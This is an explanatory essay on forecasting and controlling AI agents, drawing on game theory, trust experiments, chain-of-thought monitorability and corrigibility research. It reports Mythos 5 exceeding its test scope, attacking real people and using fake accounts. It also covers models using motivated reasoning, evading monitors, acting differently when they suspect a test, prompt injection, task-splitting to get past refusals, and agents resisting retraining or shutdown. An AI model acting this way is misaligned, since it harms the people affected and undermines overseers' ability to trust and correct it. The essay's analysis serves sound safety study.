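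This argument works for players who care only about today's payoff. Patient players might instead follow an elaborate pattern without randomness, and much of the proof rules this out. One player's gain is nearly the other's loss, and each can secure about zero by tossing a fair coin every day. So if both predict well, neither can expect to win much. But a player who was almost certain to show heads would let the other win easily. Both must therefore choose at random for arbitrarily many days in a row, which requires exact indifference, and that again has probability zero.

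### What the theorem assumes

The theorem covers two-player games with finitely many actions in which one player's gain is the other's loss and every equilibrium uses every action. Before play begins, each payoff shifts once by a small random amount, drawn independently from a continuous range. Both players know the odds of these shifts, but each sees only the shifts to their own payoffs. They are perfectly rational, care at least somewhat more about the present than the future, and learn only from the actions they observe.

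If the shifts are small enough, then for almost all payoffs it is certain that at least one player never learns to predict the other. It is also certain that play does not come close to a Nash equilibrium. ("Almost all" and "certain" here mean with probability one.)

The standard for learning to predict is lenient. Let pₜ be a player's forecast of the other's probabilities on day t, and qₜ the true probabilities. The player learns to predict if

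(1/T) × Σₜ |pₜ − qₜ|² → 0 as the number of days T grows

which permits bad forecasts as long as they become rare. In the games the theorem covers, they do not. A draft of the paper puts a bad forecast in "almost every time period", but the abstract published in 2001 says only "a positive fraction of the time", which is closer to what the theorem establishes.

A further result covers every game with finitely many players and actions. If the shifts follow a bell curve, the failure has some chance of happening but is no longer certain.

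The proof depends on perfect rationality. It would not apply to an agent that tossed a coin whenever two options were within a cent of each other, because that agent would not need to be exactly indifferent to randomise. *Learning, Hypothesis Testing, and Nash Equilibrium* studies similar players, who choose nearly the best reply, keep testing their hypothesis about the opponent against recent moves, and adopt a new one when it fails. Language-model agents are not perfectly rational either, so the theorem does not prove that they will mispredict each other.

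Imperfect agents can still get caught in the same loop. If the bakery's agent predicts that the chain will offer 420 dollars and therefore offers 421, a chain that predicts this will offer 422.

Also, the players can learn about each other's preferences only by watching each other's actions. If they could look those preferences up, they would again be playing a game with one known equilibrium.

### A grain of truth

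Eight years earlier, Kalai and Lehrer (1993), in *Rational Learning Leads to Nash Equilibrium*, had reached a seemingly opposite conclusion. Their players start with beliefs about one another's policies for the whole repeated game and revise them using *Bayes' rule*, the standard formula for updating probabilities on new evidence. If those beliefs are compatible with the policies the others have chosen, the players eventually predict future play accurately.

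An agent's beliefs are compatible if they contain a "grain of truth", meaning that they give the other agents' actual policies a probability above zero, however small.

The economist John Nachbar objected that players may find this very hard to do. Foster and Young illustrate the problem using short-sighted players of matching pennies. Suppose each player believes the other is in effect tossing a biased coin, and at first considers every possible bias equally likely. In their example, A shows heads on six of ten days. B then uses Bayes' rule to predict heads with probability 7/12, or 58 per cent.

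But A has also made a forecast, finds one option slightly better, and will certainly choose it rather than toss a coin. The true probability of heads is therefore either 100 per cent or zero, and B's estimate is wrong by at least 42 percentage points. B's beliefs covered every biased coin but assigned no probability to A's actual policy.

Nachbar argued more generally that in games like this it is hard to find a plausible set of beliefs that includes the policies those beliefs would lead the players to choose. For example, a player who believes that its opponent picks actions like a biased coin will not pick its own actions that way.

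Both theorems can be true, because Kalai and Lehrer's assumes that both players' beliefs contain the grain of truth, and the players in Foster and Young's games almost never meet that condition. If they did, both would learn to predict, but Foster and Young proved that at least one does not.

Kalai and Lehrer's result also concerns games that never end, whereas a contract for fifty weekly flour deliveries is a finite game. Sandroni and Werlang, in *A comment on 'Rational learning lead to nash equilibrium'*, found that the same condition does not guarantee that play comes anywhere near equilibrium when a game is long but finite.

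The recent proof that reasoning AI agents can approach equilibrium also assumes that the agents learn to predict one another, so its usefulness depends on how realistic that assumption is.

### What a bystander can still predict

Foster and Young are careful to say that the players are the ones who cannot predict. An outside observer may still see regular averages.

They give the example of *fictitious play*, in which each player assumes that the other will show heads as often as they have so far, and picks the best reply. In matching pennies, the share of heads approaches the equilibrium odds over time, even though both players may choose without randomising every day and neither learns to predict the other. Someone who had watched a long enough run could forecast the share of heads over the whole game quite well. Similarly, a planner can forecast average traffic on a road where daily traffic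 is chaotic.

An observer keeps this advantage only while she stays out of the game. Suppose a principal notices that her agent cuts corners mostly on Fridays, so she moves her checks to that day. If the agent notices the change, it may start cutting corners on Mondays. She is now a player and faces the same difficulty as A and B. She could choose her inspection days at random, so that the agent could predict only how often she inspects.

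### One liar among four scouts

Agents with the same goal can tell each other what they know, but they still have to decide whom to believe. Anthropic tested this in two experiments that call for opposite kinds of caution.

In one experiment, an agent made between ten and fifteen decisions, such as which of two routes to take. It could not see the facts directly, so it relied on four scripted "scouts", each of which reported some of them, such as the speed of a certain route. One scout lied at a fixed rate, and its lies affected the decisions. The agent received no warning that any scout might be unreliable, but the reports overlapped, so a lie would eventually contradict an honest report.

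If one scout says that traffic on the north road moves at 40 kilometres an hour and another says 70, either could be lying. A third scout's report of 40 suggests that the scout that said 70 is lying. Anthropic compared its models with a policy of believing every scout and a policy of ignoring the liar as soon as two other scouts had contradicted it.

Newer models generally came closer to the better policy. As the scout lied more often, Mythos 5 kept making the right choice about 85 per cent of the time, while the Sonnet models fell to 62 per cent.

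### Four colleagues who each know something

In the other experiment, agents did worse if they ignored a lone source. Anthropic gave groups of four agents a choice between two options, such as two candidates for a job. The facts that all four knew favoured the wrong option, but each agent also had facts that only it knew, and together these favoured the right one.

Suppose all four agents know the same three points in favour of Ann, and each also knows a different point in favour of Ben. Each agent alone sees three points for Ann and one for Ben, but together they have four for Ben and three for Ann. The group will find this out only if each agent mentions the point that only it knows and the others take it seriously.

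Anthropic ran 400 of these discussions for each model, and the agents voted at the end of each one. Groups running Mythos 5 voted for the right option about 85 per cent of the time, while groups running the other models did so between 17 and 36 per cent of the time. If four agents each voted by tossing a coin, a majority would choose the right option 31 per cent of the time, since a two-two tie is not a majority.

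A single agent that had all the facts was right nearly every time. The models could weigh the evidence, so the groups must have failed to share it or to take it into account. Anthropic notes that groups of people have the same trouble. Someone who alone knows a fact either doesn't mention it or stops pressing it once the rest seem to agree.

### Why no single level of suspicion works

Making agents somewhat more or less suspicious does not fix both problems, and a small calculation shows why. Suppose an agent gives a weight of 1 to a report that somebody else confirms and a weight of w to a report that nobody confirms, where w ranges from 0 (ignoring the report) to 1 (believing it fully).

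In the hiring decision, the three shared points for Ann count as 3 and the four separate points for Ben count as 4w, so the group picks Ben only if w is above 0.75.

On the road, two scouts report a speed of 40 and the liar reports 70. The agent's estimate is the weighted average

(40 + 40 + 70w) / (2 + w)

If traffic on the south road really moves at 45, the agent should go south. It will go south only if this average is below 45, which requires w to be below 0.4. No value of w is both above 0.75 and below 0.4, so an agent with one fixed level of suspicion gets at least one of these decisions wrong.

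The agent could do better by asking why nobody confirms a report. Two scouts saw the north road and contradicted the liar, but nobody contradicted the points in Ben's favour, because nobody else had the information. The agent would get both decisions right if it doubted reports that others contradicted and believed those that were only unconfirmed.

A liar could defeat that rule by making claims that nobody else can check. The agent would then need to know whether the source has been honest before and whether it stands to gain from lying. Anthropic points out that people have built institutions for this. Courts, for example, discount testimony from interested parties but protect a lone witness. Agents have few such institutions so far.

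*Architecting Trust in Artificial Epistemic Agents* (Marchal, Chan and colleagues, 2026) proposes that trust in what AI agents report should depend on demonstrated competence, on whether others can test their claims, and on good habits in handling evidence. It also recommends technical systems that record where information came from. Such a record would help an agent notice that three apparent confirmations all go back to the same scout.

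According to Anthropic, every model it tested understood in the abstract that sources have their own incentives and that a consensus can be wrong, but the models did not reliably act on this without prompting. So, as with collusion, asking an agent about gullibility does not replace testing for it.

### Many goals that fit one record

The people who oversee an agent also have to draw conclusions from incomplete evidence. They try to infer its goals from its behaviour, but the same behaviour can fit many goals.

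Suppose the bakery's agent chooses each week between a riverside mill and a hill mill. The riverside mill has always been cheaper and nearer, and the agent has chosen it a hundred times in a row. At least four utility functions fit this record.

| What the utility rewards | Score for riverside | Score for hill | Choice if the hill mill becomes cheaper |
|---|---|---|---|
| A low price | 1 | 0 | Hill |
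| A short delivery | 1 | 0 | Riverside |
| Staying with the usual supplier | 1 | 0 | Riverside |
| Nothing at all | 0 | 0 | Either |

The utility in the last row fits any behaviour, since an agent that does not care about the outcome has no reason to avoid any choice. Jørgensen and colleagues point out that such a utility is never wrong only because it makes no real predictions. They relate this to the classic finding that behaviour does not generally determine the rewards behind it, which comes from *inverse reinforcement learning*, the study of how to infer an agent's goal from its behaviour.

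Some of this ambiguity is harmless. If an agent scores flour at 400 dollars as 10, flour at 450 as 7 and no flour as 0, then doubling every score and adding 5 gives 25, 19 and 5. The agent makes the same choices with either set of scores, including choices between gambles, so a forecaster can use either.

The strength of a preference affects choices between gambles. If flour at 450 scored 3 instead of 7, the agent would make the same choices between guaranteed outcomes, but it would rather toss a coin between flour at 400 and no flour than be sure of buying at 450. Harsanyi mentions this kind of ignorance, in which everyone knows that a player prefers more money to less but not how much risk the player would take to get more.

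Long tasks add a further ambiguity, because the timing of a reward can change without changing what the agent does. One utility function might give 10 points when flour arrives. Another might give 4 when the agent places the order and 6 when the flour arrives, and subtract the 4 if the order falls through. Both total 10 for a completed order and 0 for a failed one.

More generally, let R(s, s′) be the reward for moving from situation s to situation s′, let δ be the discount factor, and attach any number Φ(s) to each situation, within some fixed limits. The new reward

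R′(s, s′) = R(s, s′) + δΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

ranks all policies in exactly the same way as the old one. Over an endless run, the added terms cancel in pairs and leave only −Φ of the starting situation, which the agent cannot change. No record of the agent's choices could distinguish R from R′, however long it was.

A forecaster also has to assume how competent an agent is. An agent that wants to save money and always picks the best option for that goal behaves exactly like one that wants to waste money and always picks the worst option for that goal. People reject the second description because they assume that agents are reasonably good at getting what they want. That assumption is less safe for agents that make mistakes. An agent that overpays for flour might be a poor bargainer, or it might care about something other than the price.

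Uncertainty about an agent's beliefs causes the same problem as uncertainty about its goals. If the agent suddenly offers 450 dollars, it may need flour urgently, or it may expect the chain to offer 440. These are different types in Harsanyi's sense, and an observer cannot tell them apart from a single offer.

### Evidence that narrows the choice

More purchases of the same kind do not help a forecaster tell whether the agent cares about price or distance. If the forecaster starts out thinking the two are equally likely, the odds are still even after a thousand more purchases from a mill that is both cheaper and nearer.

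A change to which the two explanations predict different responses can quickly show which is more likely. Suppose the hill mill cuts its price below the riverside mill's. If an agent that cares about price would switch 95 per cent of the time, and one that cares about distance only 5 per cent of the time, a single switch moves even odds to 19 to 1 in favour of price. Three independent trials with the same result move them to 6,859 to 1. A switch would also rule out loyalty to the usual supplier, or at least loyalty strong enough to outweigh the saving.

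Other tests can resolve other ambiguities. Offering the agent gambles reveals how strong its preferences are, and changing what it knows helps separate its beliefs from its goals. For example, if the owner shows the agent that the chain has already bought flour elsewhere and the agent lowers its offer, it probably made its earlier offer because it expected competition. OpenAI could have run a similar test by credibly telling some of its test agents that nobody would check how they had obtained their answers.

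Knowing how an agent was developed is also useful. An owner who knows that the developer trained the agent to minimise cost per tonne has a reason to favour the price explanation before seeing any purchases. This evidence is not conclusive, because an agent can learn a different goal from the one the developer intended.

These tests all assume that an agent behaves the same way in a trial as it would otherwise. Suppose one agent wants cheap flour and another wants its owner's approval. Both will buy from the cheaper mill whenever they think the owner is looking, so a trial cannot tell them apart if they recognise it as one. The owner would have to watch them secretly, or use evidence other than their purchases, such as the reasoning they write down before buying.

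## What transparency shows and what it leaves out

People may be able to inspect four things about an agent: its code or weights, its written reasoning, the record of its actions, and its identity, which includes who its principal is. An agent is *transparent* to the people who can inspect some of these, though they may not be able to inspect the others. For example, anyone can download an open-weight model and still not know who runs the copy that just e-mailed them.

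### Code and weights

For a Kasbah selling agent, reading the code was enough for all three tasks, because the code contained the whole price rule.

Weights are much harder to learn from, because nobody can read a model's decision rules from billions of numbers. Their main use is in experiments. Someone who has the weights can run the model in situations they choose and examine its internal activity for signs of beliefs it has not stated. This mostly helps with modelling.

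A model's weights do not include the agent's instructions, notes or tools, or the other agents it meets. *AI Agent Behavioral Science* (Zhang, Feng and colleagues, 2025) compares a model to a brain, which makes behaviour possible but does not determine it. The models behind the Hugging Face attack behaved far better with ChatGPT's usual software and instructions, so someone who had only the weights could not have known which way the agent would behave.

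### Written reasoning

An agent's written reasoning can help distinguish between explanations that fit the same actions. If the bakery's agent writes "riverside is cheapest again" before each order, the owner has some evidence that the agent is choosing by price rather than distance. In *Chain of Thought Monitorability*, Bengio, Bloom and colleagues (2025) called such reasoning a unique opportunity for AI safety but warned that some misbehaviour would still go unnoticed.

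That opportunity has since shrunk. The UK AI Security Institute's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2 December 2026) reports that several of the properties that make monitoring possible are weakening. Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues add in *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (2026) that some are weakening faster than they had expected.

One reason is that models can now do more without writing anything down. According to 凤凰网's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026), a Chinese news report on the institute's tests, GPT-6 Astra solved maths problems without written working that would take a strong competition student about 40 minutes. Earlier models managed problems that would take about 6 minutes. OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (Pachocki, 2026) concludes that models will become harder to monitor through their reasoning as developers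 scale them up.

Reading an agent's reasoning can fail in three ways, according to *Monitorability Is Trainable* (2026). The bakery's agent might leave out that it prefers a certain mill, mention this in a shorthand that nobody understands, or state the preference plainly and still have the owner draw the wrong conclusion. The paper found that training can make reasoning more informative, but it is unclear how well the gains survive further training.

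Reasoning is *faithful* if it reflects what produced the action. *Chain-of-Thought Oversight Requires Separate Evidence for Faithfulness and Monitorability* (2026) argues that this is separate from whether a monitor can use the reasoning to detect something. In one case study, a monitor succeeded although nobody had established that the reasoning was faithful. In another, a monitor did badly despite evidence that the model's internal states influenced its behaviour. An owner can use unfaithful reasoning to forecast what an agent will do if that reasoning has predicted well before. To change the agent's behaviour, however, the owner needs to know what produced it, because removing a reason the agent only stated may change nothing.

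### Records of actions

A record of actions lets people check earlier forecasts and find and repair past harm. It therefore helps with prediction and control, but agents with many different goals can produce the same record.

The record must also be complete, and someone has to search the right part of it. In July 2026 Anthropic searched about 141,000 transcripts of security tests for cases in which its models had broken into real systems, and disclosed three. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) explains that the search missed a set of transcripts containing a fourth case, from January. The company then scanned roughly 481 million transcripts and had Claude review the 9.2 million that looked most relevant. It found no other case as serious. All four incidents occurred in tests where Claude had been wrongly told that it had no internet access.

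Experts disagree about whether monitoring actions and blocking suspicious ones will be enough to prevent harm, according to UK AISI's *Will it become harder to oversee AI systems?*, which draws on 25 interviews. In the December tests, recent models got past an actions-only monitor more often than earlier models did, though the monitor still caught nearly all of the attempts that needed the most complicated steps.

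### Identity and principal

People who know whose agent they are dealing with know whom to contact, block or sue, and can make a first guess at the agent's goals. Hugging Face lacked this information for a week after the intrusion ended. The information mainly helps with control, since a fine or a complaint has to reach somebody who can act on it.

Knowing who is behind each account also lets people count how many parties they are dealing with. In July 2026, during one of UK AISI's security tests, Anthropic's Mythos 5 submitted malicious code to a real open-source project, then created several fake accounts to press the project's maintainer to accept it. The maintainer seemed to be hearing from several people but was dealing with one agent. One remedy is to ask an account whether it is run by an AI, and in June UK AISI released RealityTest, a benchmark that tests whether AI systems disclose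 what they are when asked.

A verified name still would not establish that an agent does what its principal wants. Neither Anthropic nor UK AISI wanted this attack.

### What Mythos 5 answered and what it did

That test involved retrieving a hidden piece of data from a simulated network. Internet access was available, and the safeguards that normally block cyberattacks were turned off. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that Mythos 5 went beyond the intended scope in 9 of 43 runs and affected real people and organisations. In the worst run, it called the people it was attacking "personas", as if they were characters in the exercise.

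Perhaps the model made an honest mistake and would have stopped if it had known the maintainer was real. *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026) tested this by returning to the moment just before the attack. A long-running agent works from a summary of its earlier steps, and the researchers added up to 16 clarifications to this summary, for example that the maintainer was a real person with no connection to the test. They then let the model continue on a simulated internet, so that nobody could get hurt. Separately, they asked it whether an attack would harm a real person and whether attacking was within the scope of the task.

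With about four clarifications, Mythos 5 answered more often than not that an attack would be harmful and out of scope, but its attack rate did not fall. Even with all 16 clarifications, it continued in all 25 runs, where continuing includes preparing an attack as well as carrying one out. A forecaster who relied on the model's answers would have expected it to stop.

Adding a section headed "DO NOT ATTACK" had much more effect, but the model still attacked in 3 of 25 runs. For this model, a direct prohibition predicted behaviour better than its own judgement of harm did, though neither guaranteed that it would not attack.

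Six of the seven models in the comparison often attacked in circumstances where they answered that doing so would harm real people, and Mythos 5 was the most extreme case. But the result depends partly on the question. When the researchers asked only whether the maintainer was real, the gap between answers and behaviour was clear in just three models.

Järviniemi and colleagues suggest that training in good conduct may carry over better to direct questions than to long, difficult tasks, though they lacked the information about training needed to settle this. If they are right, a model's answers to direct questions can be sincere (in whatever sense applies to a model) and still predict little about how it will act in those tasks.

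### Reasons that all point one way

The models' written reasoning did not make up for this. Depending on the model, explicit thoughts about real-world harm appeared in only 11 to 57 per cent of the runs in which it attacked, so a search for such thoughts would have missed the other attacks.

When asked whether the maintainer was real, Mythos 5 also gave many bad arguments that the maintainer was simulated. The most common was that the project contained a file of instructions for an AI coding assistant. Human programmers often use such assistants, so the file is about as likely to be there whether the maintainer is real or simulated, and it isn't evidence either way. Another was that the clock showed 2026, which was the correct year.

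The researchers catalogued 15 kinds of invalid argument, and every one favoured the conclusion that would let the model continue its task. They call this "motivated reasoning" and suspect that training rewarded conclusions that help to finish a task, whether or not they are true, though the evidence for this cause is indirect. The pattern is a problem for anyone who monitors agents by reading their reasoning, because a harmful act can come with an innocent explanation. Anthropic concluded that its own monitor would probably not have flagged a similar incident.

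One objection is that the replays were simulated, so a model that noticed this did no wrong by continuing. This is a serious objection for GPT-6 Astra, which the researchers left out of the main comparison for this reason. It is less convincing for Mythos 5, which had attacked a real person in the original run. Across a larger set of simulated tests, Mythos 5 also more often said that the services it was using were real than that they were simulated.

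Those larger tests covered 100 scenarios. Mythos 5 tried to deliver malicious code to an outsider in 60 per cent of its runs, GPT-6 Astra in 32 per cent, and GPT-5.5 and Opus 5.5 never did. The last two look equally safe on this point if judged only by their actions, but their written reasoning suggests that GPT-5.5 held back mostly because of practical obstacles, and Opus 5.5 mostly because an attack would be harmful or out of scope. Removing the obstacles would probably change GPT-5.5's behaviour more. Written reasoning can therefore improve a forecast even when it doesn't reliably show what caused the behaviour.

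### A model that suspects a test

Opus 5.5 may have done well because it suspected it was being tested. Mythos 5 considered that it might be in a test of its alignment (whether it behaves as its developers intend) in only 2 per cent of the runs examined. Later Anthropic models considered this much more often and attacked much less. Järviniemi and colleagues could not tell whether these models had become better behaved or better at recognising a test.

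By December the problem had grown. 凤凰网 reports that Claude Mythos 5.2 considered whether it was being evaluated in 96 per cent of runs in one of UK AISI's pre-release tests. Google's Gemini 4 Argon wrote in its reasoning that the evaluator was reading it.

Normally, 300 clean tests are good evidence that an agent misbehaves less than one time in a hundred. But if the agent suspects a test in 96 per cent of runs, and always behaves well when it does, only 12 of the 300 are evidence of how it behaves when it suspects nothing. An agent that misbehaved in 22 per cent of such runs would still have about a 5 per cent chance of passing all 12.

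An agent may consider whether it is in a test without believing that it is, and even if it does believe so, it may behave no differently. cheema (2026), in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, calls this consistency *evaluation invariance*. Anthropic's investigators examined Mythos 5.2's internal activity and linked awareness of a test to a concrete choice in 43 per cent of audit transcripts, up from 36 per cent for Opus 5.5. cheema objects that Anthropic gave little or no estimate of how much the awareness changed the model's behaviour, or in which direction.

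An agent that suspects its conduct is being tested may behave better than it would in deployment, but one that thinks its surroundings are fake may behave worse, because it believes nobody real can get hurt. Developers therefore cannot assume that a deployed agent will be slightly worse than it was in testing.

Comparing runs with and without suspicious agents would not settle the matter either. Agents may become suspicious mainly when a test offers an unusual temptation, so the two sets of runs might differ in more than suspicion. Researchers would need to change only the suspicion, which is an intervention in Fox's sense.

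### Programs that read each other

Agents could also inspect one another, and in theory this can change what rational agents do. Take the two bakeries again. If they set prices only once, both charge 6 dollars a loaf, although both would earn more at 8. Now suppose each owner submits a program that can read the other's program before it sets the price. One of them submits this:

*If the other program is identical to this one, charge 8. Otherwise, charge 6.*

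If the other owner submits the same text, both programs charge 8 and each bakery makes 3,600 dollars. If she submits anything else, the first program charges 6, and the most she can make against that price is 3,200. She cannot get the 4,000 dollars that a price cut normally earns, because her switch is visible and changes the price she faces. Neither owner gains by switching alone, so the high price is an equilibrium. The computer scientist Moshe Tennenholtz named this a *program equilibrium* in 2004. Unlike grim trigger, it does not rely on punishment in future weeks. Two programs that always charge 6 are also an equilibrium.

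The programs cooperate only if their text is identical. If one owner adds a space, renames a variable or uses another programming language, both programs charge 6, even though both owners wanted to cooperate. The owners would have to agree on the exact text beforehand. Language-model agents are even less likely to match, because two agents that share weights still have different principals, instructions and notes. The models that did better than the Nash equilibrium when told they faced copies of themselves had no way to check that this was true.

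### Programs that simulate each other

A less strict program could respond to the other program's behaviour instead of its exact code. It could run the other program and set the same price. But if both programs do this, each simulation starts another, and neither program ever sets a price.

Caspar Oesterheld, who studies cooperation between AI systems, proposed a solution in 2019. With a small probability, say 5 per cent, the program charges 8 without simulating the other program. Otherwise it simulates the other program and copies its price. When two such programs meet, the chain of simulations eventually reaches a program that charges 8, and every program above it copies that price. With a probability of 5 per cent, the chain is 20 programs long on average. The two programs' texts don't need to match. For example, one program could use 5 per cent and the other 4.

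Cheating still doesn't pay. An opponent that always charges 6 finds the bakery charging 8 only 5 per cent of the time, so it makes

0.05 × 4,000 + 0.95 × 3,200 = 3,240 dollars

which is less than the 3,600 from cooperating. Researchers have also designed programs that cooperate if they can prove that the other will, but proving this is far easier for a ten-line program than for a language model.

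All of this assumes that a simulated program behaves as the real one does. If an agent could recognise a simulation, it could charge 8 dollars in the simulation and 6 in the shop. A bakery that trusted the simulation would then charge 8 every time and make 2,400 dollars, while its deceptive rival would make 4,000. Agents' tests of each other would therefore have the same weakness as human tests of agents.

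These ideas have had very little practical use so far. Each agent needs the other's full code, instructions and notes, and assurance that the program it has read is the one that will run. Twenty nested runs take almost no computing power for a small pricing program, but a great deal for a language model that works for days. Because the language model's output is partly random, one simulated run also may not match the real one.

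### What openness costs

Transparency can also help sellers form a cartel at their customers' expense, as the bakeries' programs do. Agents in Anthropic's pricing game matched prices through public listings alone, and readable code would give sellers a stronger guarantee that nobody will undercut them.

Openness can also help one side exploit the other. If the mill would accept 410 dollars a tonne but can read that the bakery's agent will pay up to 450, it can hold out for 450, which costs the bakery an extra 400 dollars on ten tonnes.

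An agent's notes and reasoning may contain customers' addresses or a supplier's confidential terms, so publishing them could harm people who never agreed to use an agent. Agents may also write down less of their reasoning when they know people are reading it. OpenAI found that its agents wrote noticeably less reasoning when told that a monitor was watching, according to 凤凰网.

### Who should see what

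Most of these drawbacks depend on who can see the information. The bakery's owner needs to see her agent's spending limit and purchase record, but the mill should see neither. The mill does need to know that the buyer is an agent, whom it acts for, and whether it is authorized to buy. An independent auditor could confirm to the mill that the agent has a working spending limit without revealing the amount.

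Access to a model's reasoning currently depends partly on the vendor. *Beyond Training* (2026) reports that Anthropic can return the reasoning in full, as a summary or not at all. Google displays the full reasoning in its own console but returns only a cryptographic signature to customers' software. The signature may help show that nobody has altered the reasoning, but the bakery's owner can't use it to learn why her agent chose a mill.

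The public needs evidence about whether monitoring works more than it needs individual transcripts. *Transparency Disclosures for Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (2026) recommends that developers publish five indicators, including how faithful a model's reasoning is and how well monitors detect misbehaviour. Each has already been disclosed by at least one leading developer. Because most of these figures come from the developers' own tests, the paper also recommends giving outside auditors deeper access than the public.

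In the investigation of Mythos 5, a few researchers at UK AISI and Anthropic could read the full transcripts, while a larger group saw versions with sensitive details removed. UK AISI also agreed to share the transcripts with METR for an independent review. A competition authority looking into the two bakeries would need similar access to both agents' notes, which neither bakery should be able to read.

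## Means of control and their limits

An owner who inspects an agent and dislikes what she finds can rewrite its instructions or ask its developer to retrain it. She can also change the incentives and rules it works under, stop it, or rely on institutions such as identity checks, reputation and the courts. These methods differ in what she has to know and how quickly she has to act, and agents can find ways around all of them.

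### Instructions and training

Writing an instruction takes seconds, but the owner has to write it before the situation arises. If she didn't foresee that the mill might offer rye instead of wheat, her agent has no instruction for that case.

She also has to know that the agent will follow her instructions and not somebody else's. Current language models do not reliably separate trusted instructions from other text they read, as Syed, Ahmed and colleagues (2026) explain in their survey, *Trustworthy Agentic AI*. A mill could therefore add a line to its price list telling buyers' agents that their owners have approved 480 dollars a tonne. In one benchmark that the survey reviews, planted instructions succeeded about a quarter of the time against an agent built on GPT-4, now an old model.

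Training changes the model itself, so it affects every job the model does. But usually only the developer can do it, it is slow, and the developer has to foresee the side effects. For example, Anthropic may have made Opus 4.8 easier to cheat when it dropped the training that had contributed to Opus 4.7's dishonesty.

Training a model to refuse harmful requests does little good if no copy of the model can detect the harm. Anderson describes how attackers known as GTG-1002 had Claude break an operation into harmless-looking subtasks, which other copies of Claude then carried out.

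An agent may even have a reason to resist retraining. One that wants cheap flour will get less of it if its owner retrains it to want good flour. *Corrigibility Transformation* proposes a way to modify nearly any goal so that the agent accepts retraining without becoming worse at its job. The agent predicts the reward it would earn if it could block changes without penalty, and it receives that predicted reward even when it accepts them, so it gains nothing by blocking them.

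### Incentives and rules of interaction

The bakery's owner cannot retrain the restaurant chain's agent, but a marketplace that both businesses use can change which actions are profitable, for example by fining buyers that back out of an order. Such a rule can work on any developer's agents, as long as they respond to incentives.

Whoever designs a rule has to know what the agents want and which equilibrium the rule will lead to. The designer usually has time to work this out, because the rule only has to be ready before the agents start. But agents that know about a rule can adapt to it. For example, a buyer might split its order among several accounts so that it loses little by backing out of one.

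Rules between agents are necessary even if every agent serves its principal perfectly. *Cooperation and Control in Delegation Games* (Sourbut, Hammond and Wood, 2024) separates the problem of controlling each agent from the problem of getting agents to cooperate. A *delegation game* has several principals, each with one agent, and only the agents act. Each outcome has a score for every agent and every principal. The paper uses four measures, each from 0 to 1. The last column applies them to the two bakeries whose agents charged 6 or 8 dollars a loaf.

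| Measure | What it captures | The two bakeries |
|---|---|---|
| Individual alignment | How closely an agent's preferences match its principal's (1 if identical, 0 if opposite) | 1 |
| Individual capability | How close an agent comes to its best possible response to the others (0 is its worst response) | 1 |
| Collective alignment | How closely each agent's preferences match the group's combined utility (1 if all agents want the same thing) | 0.04 |
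| Collective capability | How much of the gap between the worst equilibrium and the best joint result the agents close | 0 |

Individual alignment takes some care to calculate, because doubling all of an agent's scores does not change what it wants. Sourbut and colleagues first rescale the agent's utility u and the principal's utility û to a standard size and midpoint. Then

individual alignment = 1 − ½ × (distance between û and u)

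Individual capability is simpler to score. If the other bakery charges 6, an agent earns 3,200 dollars by charging 6 and 2,400 by charging 8. Charging 6 therefore scores 1, charging 8 scores 0, and choosing between them by coin toss scores 0.5.

Both owners have perfect control of their agents, yet each makes $3,200 when each could have made $3,600. The lost $400 is a quarter of the difference between an owner's worst result ($2,400) and her best ($4,000).

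The loss can be far larger. Suppose two agents share a booking system, and each can send requests at a normal rate or flood it. If both hold back, each principal gets 0.99. If both flood the system, each gets 0.01. If only one does, its principal gets 1 and the other gets nothing. This is another prisoner's dilemma, so both agents flood the system. Sourbut and colleagues prove that the loss in a game like this can come arbitrarily close to the whole range of payoffs, even though there is only one equilibrium and control is already perfect, so a principal would gain nothing by spending more money on making her agent obedient.

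Giving the agents similar goals is not always enough either. The paper describes games with many possible actions in which the agents want almost the same thing and control is perfect, yet the only equilibrium is close to the worst result.

The four measures count only the principals' welfare, so the bakeries' agents could raise their collective capability from 0 to 1 by forming a cartel at customers' expense. Whoever sets the rules has to decide whether to encourage the agents to cooperate.

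Someone overseeing AI agents has to find out whether a problem comes from the agents' alignment or their capability. In tests on randomly generated games, Sourbut and colleagues found it much easier to estimate alignment than capability from a record of outcomes. To estimate both individual and collective capability, an observer has to see the agents act alone and together.

### Stopping an agent

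Incentives do not help much once an agent is doing damage. Someone then has to notice the problem, know which switch to use and act before the next irreversible step, but agents act far more often than people check on them. Syed and colleagues list "approval fatigue" as a problem with human review, since a person who has approved 200 sensible orders may not read the next one. OpenAI's on-call staff could have stopped the ExploitGym run in June but saw no reason to.

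An agent might try to avoid being stopped by hiding what it is doing, finishing before anyone can object, or disabling its off switch. An agent is *corrigible* if it accepts correction or shutdown by the people entitled to give it. Some researchers also require that a corrigible agent never cause its own shutdown, but *Revisiting the shutdown problem* (2026) drops this condition, because an agent about to cause a catastrophe perhaps should encourage people to stop it.

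In 2017 Hadfield-Menell and colleagues introduced the *off-switch game*, which shows why an agent might accept being stopped. Suppose the bakery's agent is considering an order that is equally likely to gain the bakery 100 dollars or lose it 80. The bakery gains 10 dollars on average if the agent places the order, and nothing if the agent switches itself off. If the agent waits and the owner knows which kind of order it is, she approves a good one and stops a bad one. Her knowledge raises the average gain to 50 dollars, so the agent defers to her.

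If the owner makes the wrong decision with probability q, waiting is worth

½ × 100 × (1 − q) − ½ × 80 × q = 50 − 90q

and the agent does better by going ahead without her once q is above 44 per cent. It also does better by going ahead if asking her costs more than 40 dollars. *CIRL corrigibility is fragile* makes the general point that this kind of deference depends on a rational human, free feedback and a game played only once. Private information can undermine it too. *The Oversight Game* (2025) cites a finding that even an agent with the right goals may resist shutdown if it knows things that the human does not.

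*Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* (2025) proposes another approach, which does not depend on the agent's uncertainty. It ranks safety goals, such as keeping the off switch working, strictly above the task, so no gain on the task could justify disabling the switch.

### When corrigible agents form an incorrigible group

The original off-switch game has one agent. *The Multi-Agent Off-Switch Game* (Agrawal, Ebadian and Hammond, 2026) proves that agents that are each corrigible alone can still bypass the human when they are together.

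Each agent can act, wait for approval or switch itself off. An agent is *individually corrigible* if waiting is at least as good for it as its other two options when all the other agents are off. A *group* is corrigible if it meets two conditions. Everyone waiting must be an equilibrium, and in every equilibrium, waiting must be at least as good for each agent as its other options. (Only equilibria without random choices count.)

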